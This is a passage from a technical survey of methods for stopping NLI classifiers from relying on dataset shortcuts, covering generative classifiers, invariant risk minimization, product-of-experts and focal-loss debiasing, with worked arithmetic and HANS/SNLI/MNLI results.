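Σ_P p(y | P, H) · p(P | H) = p(y | H) · Σ_P p(P | y, H) = p(y | H),

because the probabilities of all premises add up to 1. If the prior is uniform, no hypothesis favours any label on average. However, the average is over premises as the model itself distributes them, which may differ from real ones. The proof also says nothing about accuracy, since a model that ignored its label token would satisfy it too.

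A uniform prior has the same effect as dividing the best prediction from both sentences by the best prediction from the hypothesis alone. This quotient is also the optimal main model in a product of experts with a perfect hypothesis-only model, according to Xiong and colleagues. The two approaches therefore aim at the same classifier, but a product of experts depends on accurate confidence from its bias-only model, while the generative approach depends on a good model of premises.

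### Measuring reliance on an inserted token

To test this, Asael and colleagues put a label token before each MNLI hypothesis, much as He and colleagues had done on SNLI. They varied p, the probability of deliberately attaching the correct token, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the token matched the label on 40% to 93% of training examples. At each strength they trained BERT both as an ordinary classifier and as a generative one, and measured reliance on the token in two ways:

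- The gap, Δ, is accuracy with tokens as in training minus accuracy with random tokens.
- The correlation, ρ, compares the model with one that always chooses the label named by the token.

The paper gives no formula for ρ, but its results suggest that ρ measures whether the two models are right on the same examples. If it compared their predicted labels, any accurate model would score well above zero on ordinary SNLI, because the hypothesis-only model is right about 70% of the time. If it compares where they are right and wrong, the published accuracies imply a ρ of about 0.24 for an ordinary classifier on SNLI and −0.03 for a generative one, and the reported values are 0.27 and −0.03.

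As the token got stronger, both measures rose quickly for the ordinary classifier and stayed near zero for the generative one. On hard MNLI examples with no token, the generative model's accuracy was about the same at every strength, while the ordinary classifier's fell steadily and ended up below it. Without any inserted token, the ordinary BERT classifier scores 76.3% on hard MNLI examples and the generative one scores 54.7%. If the generative model stayed near 54.7%, the ordinary classifier must have lost about 20 points before falling below it.

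A low gap and a low correlation are not enough to make a good classifier, because random guessing also produces values near zero.

### What the generative model gives up

These models lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary data with no inserted token. The table shows results for BART, a language model pretrained to restore corrupted text. BART did better than BERT as a generator. Each cell lists accuracy on the ordinary test set, then on the hard subset.

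| Model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | 70.4 / 31.6 | 57.9 / 37.8 |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8 / 81.0 | 85.7 / 78.8 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 70.8 / 73.2 | 64.2 / 64.1 |
| Generative, hypothesis-only prior | 84.4 / 67.2 | 73.9 / 60.8 |
| Generative, then fine-tuned | 86.3 / 82.2 | 79.7 / 76.5 |

With a uniform prior, the generative model does about equally well on ordinary and hard examples, but it is 20 points worse than the ordinary classifier on SNLI and 21 points worse on MNLI. The loss of shortcuts can't explain the whole gap, because the generative model is also worse than the classifier on the hard subsets.

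Asael and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of generating premises. Most words in a premise have nothing to do with the label, but the generative model has to learn to predict them all. When people marked the words that explained an SNLI label, they chose fewer than 21% of the words in the premise on average. The premises the model generates are repetitive and often do not reflect the label. For the hypothesis that a woman is very happy, it generated the same premise for entailment and neutral, that a woman in a white shirt is smiling, and changed only the colour of the shirt for contradiction.

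The training loss provides little incentive to use the label. Knowing which of three labels is correct reduces the average loss on a premise by at most log 3, or 1.10, regardless of the premise's length. For a 20-word premise with a loss of 2 per word, that is less than 3% of the total. An inserted token makes the possible reduction even smaller, because the hypothesis then reveals most of what the label would add. If the token is right 93% of the time, the maximum reduction is only 0.29. At full strength, the token is always right, so the reduction is zero and the model can ignore the label, as in the toy example. The published curves stop at p = 0.9, so they don't show how performance changes as the token approaches full strength.

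A larger model reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. With the largest version of T5 (11 billion parameters), the generative classifier scored 76.8% on SNLI and 78.5% on the hard subset, compared with 92.8% and 85.0% for the ordinary classifier.

### Fine-tuning the premise model to classify

As a remedy, Asael and colleagues fine-tuned the generative model to choose the right label. During training, they calculated label probabilities with Bayes' rule, using a frozen hypothesis-only model as the prior, and minimised cross-entropy loss. At test time they went back to a uniform prior. On SNLI, the fine-tuned BART scored slightly higher than the ordinary classifier on hard examples but 4.5 points lower on the ordinary test set. Some reliance on the hypothesis returned, and the gap between its scores on the two sets was 4.1 points, compared with 9.7 for the ordinary classifier.

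The fine-tuning loss is

L = −log [p(P | y, H) · b_y / Σ_k p(P | k, H) · b_k],

where b is the hypothesis-only model's prediction. This is a product of experts in which the main model's probabilities come from how well it predicts the premise. Their ablations suggest that the product does most of the work. On the SNLI development data, skipping the generative training and going straight to this loss gave 80.5% on hard examples, against 80.6% for the full procedure. Using a uniform prior during fine-tuning lowered the score to 77.2% and doubled the gap, from 6.6 points to 13.2.

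A standard product of experts also loses less accuracy on ordinary examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT got the same 82.2% on the hard SNLI test examples while keeping 90.1% on the ordinary ones. The fine-tuned generative model has no reported results with the inserted token, so it is unclear how much of the original protection it keeps.

### Which part of the input to predict

Generating the hypothesis is easier than generating the premise. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, compared the two directions using recurrent networks. Predicting the hypothesis from the premise and label gave 82.2% on SNLI, while predicting the premise gave 77.1%. One reason may be that SNLI's workers also wrote each hypothesis from a premise and a label. Another may be that an entailed hypothesis usually contains less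 information than its premise, so a model predicting the premise has the harder task of inventing the missing details.

But predicting the hypothesis gives no protection against a code in the hypothesis. The code is then part of what the model predicts, so its probability under each label counts as evidence. A code that is right 93% of the time would favour the label it indicates by 28 to 1 over either alternative.

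Some generative classifiers predict the whole input from the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested one on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Its accuracy on its worst group of comments was 61.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same network trained as an ordinary classifier. Its average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%. Li and colleagues argue that such models rely most on whichever features agree with the label most consistently. In their simulations, when the real feature was reliable, the generative classifier nearly ignored a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier when the real feature was noisy. An inserted code is much more consistent than the wording of an entailment, so this tendency could hurt a generative classifier trained on NLI.

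### Shortcuts that involve both sentences

The premise model can handle any shortcut that is entirely in the hypothesis, even if researchers don't know what it is. In principle that includes the Excluder and Dependent codes from Clark and colleagues' experiments, although Asael and colleagues tested only a token that names the likely label. But the premise model would treat a code in the premise as evidence, for the same reason that a model predicting the hypothesis treats a code in the hypothesis as evidence.

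Word overlap is a problem for these models because it depends on both sentences. Entailed pairs in MNLI tend to share words, so a model trained to predict the premise learns that the premise is likely to repeat words from the hypothesis when the label is entailment. A uniform prior over labels corrects only for bias in the hypothesis alone, so the overlap bias remains.

Asael and colleagues tried to fix this by masking every word that didn't appear in both sentences and having the model restore the full text. On MNLI, this removed the accuracy gap between ordinary examples and ones where the shared words mislead, but accuracy on ordinary examples was 63.7%, compared with 86.4% for a standard classifier. On the three parts of HANS, where guessing would score 50%, the model scored 50.7% on lexical overlap, 57.7% on subsequences and 53.2% on constituents. Asael and colleagues suggest that HANS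 is too unfamiliar to the model, because its sentence pairs share almost all their words, while MNLI pairs often share only one or two.

A more basic problem is that the method fails when the premise and hypothesis share every word, as in "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". The method then masks nothing, so the model has nothing to predict, the text is equally probable under all three labels, and the classifier can only guess. The answer depends on word order, which is in the part of the input that the method treats as the shortcut.

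## Training data in which the shortcut varies in strength

The methods described so far treat the training set as a single pool, where a code that matches the label 80% of the time has the same statistics as a genuine clue that is right 80% of the time. To tell them apart, a debiasing method needs other information, such as where the shortcut is in the input or how quickly models learn it. When the data comes from several sources, a method can instead use differences between them. If the code matches the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in another, while the genuine clue is equally reliable in both, this variation distinguishes the code from the clue.

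*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to use such variation. Its example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in another 90% do. A model trained on all the photographs together learns to associate green with cows. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats each country's photographs as a separate environment and looks for a single predictor that is optimal in both.

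### The two-level objective

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns that list into a prediction. Let R^e be the average loss in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss R^e than w.

If Φ passes the code on to the classifier, the best classifier for the 90% environment relies more on the code than the best classifier for the 70% environment does. No single w is then optimal in both environments, so Φ does not satisfy the condition.

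Checking the condition would mean training a new classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1. It treats the whole model as Φ, fixes w at the number 1, and minimises

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Multiplying all of a model's scores by a number above 1 makes the model more confident, and a number below 1 makes it less so. The derivative is zero if neither change would lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives standard training.

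This example uses a task with two labels, to keep the arithmetic short, and a model that relies entirely on a token. The model gives the label named by the token a score of s and the other label a score of zero, so its probability for the named label is q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If the token is right with probability p in some environment, the derivative there is s(q − p). The token is right 80% of the time over the two environments together, so standard training arrives at q = 0.8 and s = 1.39. The table compares this model with one that uses a feature that is right 75% of the time in both environments.

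| Feature used | How often it is right | Model's confidence | Derivative | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, environment 1 | 70% | 80% | +0.139 | 0.019 |
| Token, environment 2 | 90% | 80% | −0.139 | 0.019 |
| Stable feature, environment 1 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Stable feature, environment 2 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss, summed over the environments, is 1.00 for a model that uses the token and 1.12 for one that uses the stable feature, so standard training favours the token. At λ = 10, the penalty raises the token model's total to 1.38, while the stable feature's total stays at 1.12. A less confident model that used the token would incur a smaller penalty, but its total would still be above 1.12 at this λ.

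The penalty in this example grows with the square of the gap in the token's accuracy between the environments. It is 25 times smaller if the token is right 78% and 82% of the time, and zero if the two accuracies are equal. Consistent with this, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) found in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRMv1 works better the more the shortcut's strength varies between training environments.

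### When the genuine signal is stronger than the shortcut

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on sorting handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 17.1% with standard training and 66.9% with IRMv1, compared with 73.0% for a model given the digits in grey.

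They had also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of a digit could predict its label at most 75% of the time and colour was the better clue. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that IRMv1 can do worse than standard training when the stable feature is the stronger one. They reduced the task to two yes-or-no features. The stable feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. When the shortcut was reversed, so that it was right only 10% of the time, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for a predictor that ignored the shortcut, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for IRMv1 with a very large λ.

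IRMv1 fails here because its penalty checks only the overall level of confidence. The predictor it picks is too confident when the two features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in each environment, so scaling all the scores up or down doesn't help, and the penalty is zero even though the predictor uses the shortcut. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't fix this. In the example, the failure raises the loss but doesn't lower accuracy, because all three predictors still follow the stronger feature when the two disagree. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured in this way, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training, although it had done much better than standard training on the original coloured digits.

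### An inserted token in toy data and in SNLI

Dranker and colleagues tested IRMv1 on NLI in three stages, each closer to ordinary data than the last. They used two environments of equal size throughout. They trained their IRM models first with a small λ and then with a very large one (1 and 10,000 for BERT).

The first stage was a version of the toy task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if their first letters match. Dranker and colleagues flipped about a quarter of the labels. They then added to each hypothesis a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the labels were correct and the added letter always indicated the wrong one. Standard training scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test, as a model that used only the added letter would. IRM scored 75.4% on the training data and 100% on the test,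 as a model that used only the first letters would.

In the second stage, they fine-tuned BERT on all of SNLI, adding a token before each hypothesis. The token indicated the correct label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, and a wrong label in the rest. They added no label noise.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time | Randomised test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
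| Standard | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Standard, no token in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

IRM recovered 49% of the accuracy lost on the randomised test and 44% of the accuracy lost on the reversed test. The choice of token made little difference. With three sets of ordinary words that never occur in SNLI, such as "scholarly", IRM scored between 82.9% and 84.4% on the reversed test, while standard training scored below 79%.

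The advantage shrank from 100 points to 4 mainly because standard training no longer failed. BERT gets about 90% of SNLI right from the sentences, while the token is right 80% of the time, so a model gains less from relying on the token under standard training. Standard training lost 10 points on the reversed test, and no method could have gained much more than that. IRM recovered less than half of this loss. The analysis by Kamath and colleagues makes that less surprising, because the genuine signal in SNLI is stronger than the token.

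### Environments made from natural shortcuts

In the third stage, Dranker and colleagues used the shortcuts that annotators had left. They couldn't reassign these as they had the token, so they sorted the examples with a bias-only model. For clues in the hypothesis, this was a BERT given only the hypothesis, and for word overlap, it was a small network given measures of overlap. They counted an example as free of the shortcut if the bias-only model was nearly undecided. They split the rest into two groups by whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. They then mixed the groups so that the shortcut was right for 70% of the affected examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

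| Shortcut and training | No shortcut | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis clues in SNLI, standard | 84.5 | 97.4 | 62.6 |
| Hypothesis clues in SNLI, IRM | 82.6 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap in MNLI, standard | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 |
| Word overlap in MNLI, IRM | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 |

The SNLI rows give accuracy, and the MNLI rows give F1 averaged over two classes, entailment and everything else. On examples where the shortcut misleads, IRM gained 2.5 points on SNLI and 1.5 on MNLI. These gains are small given that the standard deviation of IRM's scores between runs was 2.3 points on SNLI and 3.9 on MNLI. IRM also lost 1.8 points on SNLI and 1.5 on MNLI on examples without the shortcut, where no longer relying on it should not lower scores.

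Part of the remaining gap may come from doubtful examples rather than shortcuts. Only three of five annotators agreed on the label in 31% of the SNLI examples where the clue misleads, compared with 11% of those where it is right.

The MNLI gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 59.7% on entailed pairs with little overlap, though it varied greatly between runs. It fell from 80.7% to 77.8% on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. On HANS, which tests the second kind of pair, standard training scored under 6% on all three heuristics and IRM scored even lower.

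IRM's main advantage is that it doesn't require a description of the shortcut. Dranker and colleagues lost that advantage in this stage because they needed a bias-only model to build the environments.

### Strength, prevalence and data size

Dranker and colleagues next varied one property of the data at a time and measured accuracy where the shortcut misleads.

As the shortcut's strength in the two environments rose from 50% and 70% to 80% and 100%, standard training performed steadily worse. IRM's performance held roughly steady when the shortcut was an inserted token. With natural shortcuts, it declined more slowly than that of standard training, except in the runs that failed altogether.

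IRM, by contrast, improved as the share of SNLI examples containing the token rose from 10% to 100%, but it overtook standard training only at the high end. Dranker and colleagues suggest that each example with the shortcut adds to the penalty's evidence that the shortcut's link to the label is unstable, so a rare shortcut adds little.

With the inserted token, IRM matched or beat standard training at every data size from 25,000 to 500,000 examples, though it was less stable with less data. With natural shortcuts, standard training was better on small datasets. For word overlap, IRM beat standard training only at the largest size tested, 150,000 examples.

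In the smaller experiments with natural shortcuts, some IRM runs collapsed and scored near chance even on their own training data, which makes such runs easy to spot without out-of-distribution data. A model that gives every label a score of zero has no penalty, because multiplying zero by anything changes nothing. The ordinary loss is supposed to prevent this solution, but a penalty weight λ of 10,000 can outweigh it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that in a finite sample even a stable feature is slightly more reliable in one environment than in another, so a strict enough penalty rules out every model except the one that gives every label a score of zero.

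### Three causes of a shortcut

An inserted label code exists because of the label, but shortcuts can arise in other ways. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two. In confounding, a hidden common cause affects both the label and the feature. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes and also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, which links a positive tone to helpfulness. In selection, the way examples are chosen for the dataset creates the link. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will appear to be linked to high ratings.

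Veitch and colleagues proved that the condition a debiased model should satisfy depends on whether the text determines the label or the label determines the text. If the text determines the label, as a review's quality determines its helpfulness, and the shortcut is correlated with the label only through confounding, a model that ignores the shortcut makes predictions that are statistically independent of it. If the label determines the text, the predictions need to be independent of the shortcut only among examples with the same label. Training a model to meet the wrong condition can make it discard useful information or keep using the shortcut.

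Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM handles all of these causes. They used three classification tasks other than NLI: whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is for a thriller or a romance. They froze all the weights of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, used it to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. Each dataset had two training environments and a reversed test.

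- Label: they inserted a word tied to the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word in the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also gave 20% of the training examples random wrong labels.
- Confounding: a hidden variable changed some of the labels, and the inserted word followed that variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
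- Selection: they inserted nothing. They chose examples so that an existing feature, such as the length of an article, fitted the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

Each cell gives accuracy with standard training, then with IRM.

| Cause and test | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, reversed | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
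| Label, as in training | 81.4 → 75.8 | 81.0 → 76.9 | 81.2 → 79.0 |
| Confounding, reversed | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Confounding, as in training | 86.9 → 83.3 | 86.2 → 74.5 | 74.0 → 71.8 |
| Selection, reversed | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |
| Selection, as in training | 84.3 → 78.8 | 92.6 → 88.1 | 79.4 → 71.6 |

IRM beat standard training on all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower in distribution. The confounding results are doubtful, however, because an appendix that reports accuracy at several levels of label noise shows standard training beating IRM under confounding on every dataset and at every level. On news with 20% noise, the appendix gives 81.4% for standard training and 77.0% for IRM, while the main results give 24.4% and 69.9%. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the difference and write that IRM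 always did better.

They also varied the gap between the environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed, at 85% for the label and selection settings. With no gap, IRM did no better than standard training. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. They don't give a minimum gap. With 40,000 book reviews in each environment, chance typically produces a difference of only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a gap of two or three points stands out clearly from chance. Smaller datasets would need a wider gap.

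### How much the label noise matters

The same appendix shows how the wrong labels that Grunenwald and colleagues added affect the result for label-generated words. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test, averaged over shortcut strengths, again with standard training first.

| Wrong labels in training | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 → 67.6 | 80.7 → 73.3 | 51.6 → 68.5 |
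| 10% | 24.8 → 67.1 | 64.5 → 78.2 | 35.0 → 71.6 |
| 20% | 11.2 → 67.2 | 41.0 → 80.2 | 14.9 → 73.3 |
| 25% | 6.1 → 67.2 | 30.9 → 80.5 | 7.5 → 73.8 |

With 20% label noise, IRM's accuracy hardly changes on book reviews and rises on the other two datasets, while the accuracy of standard training falls sharply. The noise makes the text less predictive of the training label, but the inserted word remains as predictive as before because Grunenwald and colleagues inserted it to match the noisy label. Averaged over the three datasets, IRM's gain over standard training is 12 points with correct labels and 51 with 20% noise. On news, where the text is most predictive of the label, IRM does worse than standard training when the labels are correct. One would expect this from Kamath and colleagues' two-feature example.

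Other settings contain wrong labels too. By the recipe for confounding, the hidden variable makes about 20% of the labels wrong for book reviews, 30% for news and 12.5% for film descriptions. IRM's gains in the main results are larger where more labels are wrong, at 13.7, 45.5 and 6.9 points respectively. Under selection, the main result for film descriptions (20.9%) is close to the appendix's figure with 20% noise (20.0%) and far from its figure without noise (54.2%), so that setting probably had noise. The main results for book reviews and news under selection match the noise-free figures, and IRM still gained 17.7 and 8.0 points.

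### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tried two shortcuts that already carry meaning. The first was gender in short biographies, which the model had to sort into two professions, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions (28% to 72%) than for dissimilar ones (58% to 85%), because biographies from similar professions contain fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

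The other test inserted actors' names into only 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other, and the test added no label noise.

| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
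| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

This experiment measures clean accuracy directly. IRM lowered it by 4.3 points and raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names by 9.7 points. With IRM, a misleading name reduced accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, but that average combines two opposite errors. Accuracy on negative reviews fell by 14.8 points when Freeman's name appeared in them. Accuracy on positive reviews rose by 5.1 points when Sandler's name appeared, so the model had begun to treat his name as weak evidence of a good review. A λ of 10 avoided this reversal and slightly raised accuracy over the three kinds of review together, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but misleading names still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

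### Why the two papers disagree

When the shortcut was a token tied to the label, the experimenters in both papers built environments with shortcut strengths of 70% and 90%. The choice of environments therefore can't explain why IRM's gain on the reversed test was 4 points in SNLI and 38 to 58 points in the other three tasks.

Label noise explains most of the difference. The large gains in Dranker and colleagues' toy task and on the coloured digits were measured with about a quarter of the labels flipped, whereas SNLI had no added noise. Grunenwald and colleagues used correct labels and found an average gain of 12 points, which is much closer to the SNLI result.

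The frozen encoder probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. Fine-tuning lets BERT build features suited to the task, and on SNLI those features predicted the label better than the token did. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder can use only the fixed numbers it is given, and the repeated word affects those numbers throughout the text. Freezing may also help IRM itself. Grunenwald and colleagues note that a model with many trainable weights can satisfy the penalty without generalising as intended, and a linear classifier has far fewer ways to do so. But they didn't repeat their experiments with fine-tuning, and the tasks also differ, so nobody has measured how much the encoder contributes.

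The choice of λ also favours the newer paper, because Grunenwald and colleagues based it on accuracy on the reversed tests, whereas Dranker and colleagues used only in-distribution data to decide when to stop training. Most nearby values of λ gave similar results, though.

### Where the environments come from

IRM requires each training example to be assigned to an environment, and the split has to be informative. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them provides no information. Splitting on an arbitrary feature can create new misleading correlations. Label proportions also matter. If the label determines the text and one environment contains more contradictions than another, the best predictor differs between them even when it uses only genuine clues, so the penalty discourages the model from using those clues.

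Two environments may also be too few. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved for a linear model of the data that IRM succeeds only if there are more environments than dimensions along which the shortcuts vary. Few environments are needed when the shortcut is a single token, but many could be needed when the shortcuts come from the habits of thousands of annotators. For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can come very close to satisfying the IRMv1 objective and still score almost zero when the shortcuts are reversed.

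The experimenters in both papers built their environments around a shortcut they already knew. Naturally occurring sources, such as MNLI's genres, would be a fairer test of a method meant for unknown shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues write that Dranker and colleagues tried the genres, but that paper contains no such experiment. If "not" signals contradiction as strongly in fiction as in telephone conversations, splitting MNLI by genre will not lead IRM to discard it, however large λ is. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, where IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, likewise say that practical versions of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned standard training.

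## Word overlap in MNLI and the cost in clean accuracy

Researchers have tested debiasing methods on the link between word overlap and entailment in MNLI more than on any other natural shortcut. They train a model on MNLI, then measure its clean accuracy on the MNLI development set and use HANS to measure how much it relies on overlap.

The word-overlap shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI, so researchers have to choose the features that describe it to the bias-only model. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* uses five: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur there, what share of them do, and the average and largest distance in meaning between the words of the two sentences. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also check whether the hypothesis is a complete phrase in the premise's grammatical structure. Both sets of features closely follow the three heuristics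 behind HANS, so these experiments test debiasing with an unusually good description of the shortcut.

### The debiased focal loss

Besides a product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a stronger form of example reweighting, the debiased focal loss:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y.

b_y and p_y are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the true label. At γ = 0 this is standard training, and at γ = 1 it is ordinary reweighting. The default is γ = 2. If the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight is 0.1 at γ = 1, 0.01 at γ = 2 and 0.001 at γ = 3.

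A larger γ can overcorrect. The Indicator code, for example, gives the right label on 800 of 1,000 examples. At γ = 2, each of those 800 has a weight of 0.04, totalling 32, and each of the other 200 has a weight of 0.81, totalling 162. The code is then right for only 16% of the weighted data, compared with 47% at γ = 1. It would carry no information at 33%, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.4. Ordinary reweighting therefore leaves some of this shortcut in place, while the default focal loss trains the model to avoid the label that the code indicates. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues didn't try their loss on an inserted code, where a randomised test would reveal such a reversal.

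### Accuracy on HANS

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. The first five rows come from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and the last four from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Example reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Bias product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
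| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |
| Standard training | 84.5 | 61.9 | 98.4 | 25.4 |
| Product of experts, trained jointly | 84.2 | 66.3 | 96.0 | 36.6 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0 | 69.3 | 90.0 | 48.5 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.8 | 72.0 | not given | not given |

Reweighting and the default focal loss give BERT almost the same overall HANS score, but reweighting lowers accuracy on entailed pairs by 21 points and raises it on the others by 34, while the focal loss lowers it by 8 and raises it by 23. The bias product causes the largest shift and leaves BERT less accurate on entailed pairs than on the others. Part of each change comes from BERT answering "entailment" less often. It gives that answer on 86% of HANS pairs after standard training, 59% after reweighting and 47% after the bias product,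 while the correct share is 50%.

The lexical overlap part of HANS shows this most clearly. Averaged over both classes, BERT's accuracy there was 72.7% with both standard training and reweighting. Reweighting changed which answer BERT tended to give but did not make it better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. The bias product lowered accuracy to 67.5%. The gains from both methods came entirely from the subsequence and constituent parts, where accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points.

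The methods also rank in nearly the opposite order from their ranking on inserted tokens. Reweighting recovered the least accuracy on all three kinds of token but did best of the four methods here. Learned-mixin, which did well on the Dependent version, added only 1.6 points, or 3.8 with an entropy penalty tuned on HANS itself. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs and suspect that the more complex methods made BERT's training less stable. The data probably matter too, since reweighting needs examples without the shortcut, and overlap reveals the label in relatively few MNLI examples.

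Clark and colleagues' recurrent network gained much less than BERT. Its HANS accuracy rose from 50.6% to at most 53.7%. With the entropy penalty, its accuracy fell from 98% to 58% on entailed pairs and rose from 3% to 48% on non-entailed pairs. The network had mostly stopped following the heuristic but had learned little else that could distinguish the two classes.

The focal loss at γ = 3 has the highest score in the table, 72.0%, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose that γ by its results on HANS, to match how learned-mixin's penalty was tuned. Compared with the default γ, it raised that score by 2.7 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points.

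### DRiFt's results are F1 scores

He and colleagues report HANS results for DRiFt as F1 scores, which readers can't compare directly with accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of a model's "entailment" answers are right) and recall (how many of the entailed pairs it finds). A model can get an F1 of 66.7 for entailment on HANS by always answering "entailment", which gives it a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, but its F1 for non-entailment is then 0.

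Each HANS cell gives BERT's F1 for entailment, then for non-entailment. MNLI results are accuracies.

| Training method | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5 | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis-only | 84.3 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| DRiFt, bag-of-words | 82.1 | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
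| DRiFt, hand-chosen features | 81.7 | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Deletion, hand-chosen features | 51.7 | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

Since half of each part of HANS is entailment, the two F1 scores together determine the accuracy. If a model is right on a share a of the entailed pairs and a share n of the others, then

F1 for entailment = 2a / (2 + a − n) and F1 for non-entailment = 2n / (2 + n − a).

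For DRiFt with hand-chosen features, the lexical overlap scores are a = 87% and n = 62%, which give an accuracy of about 75%. Over all three parts, the same calculation gives about 52% for standard training and 69% for DRiFt. DRiFt's 69% is close to the figures for reweighting and the focal loss, but He and colleagues' standard model started about 10 points lower than the other standard models.

Removing the training examples whose labels can be predicted from word overlap reverses the original bias. BERT now answers "non-entailment" for almost every example in HANS, and its MNLI accuracy falls to 51.7%.

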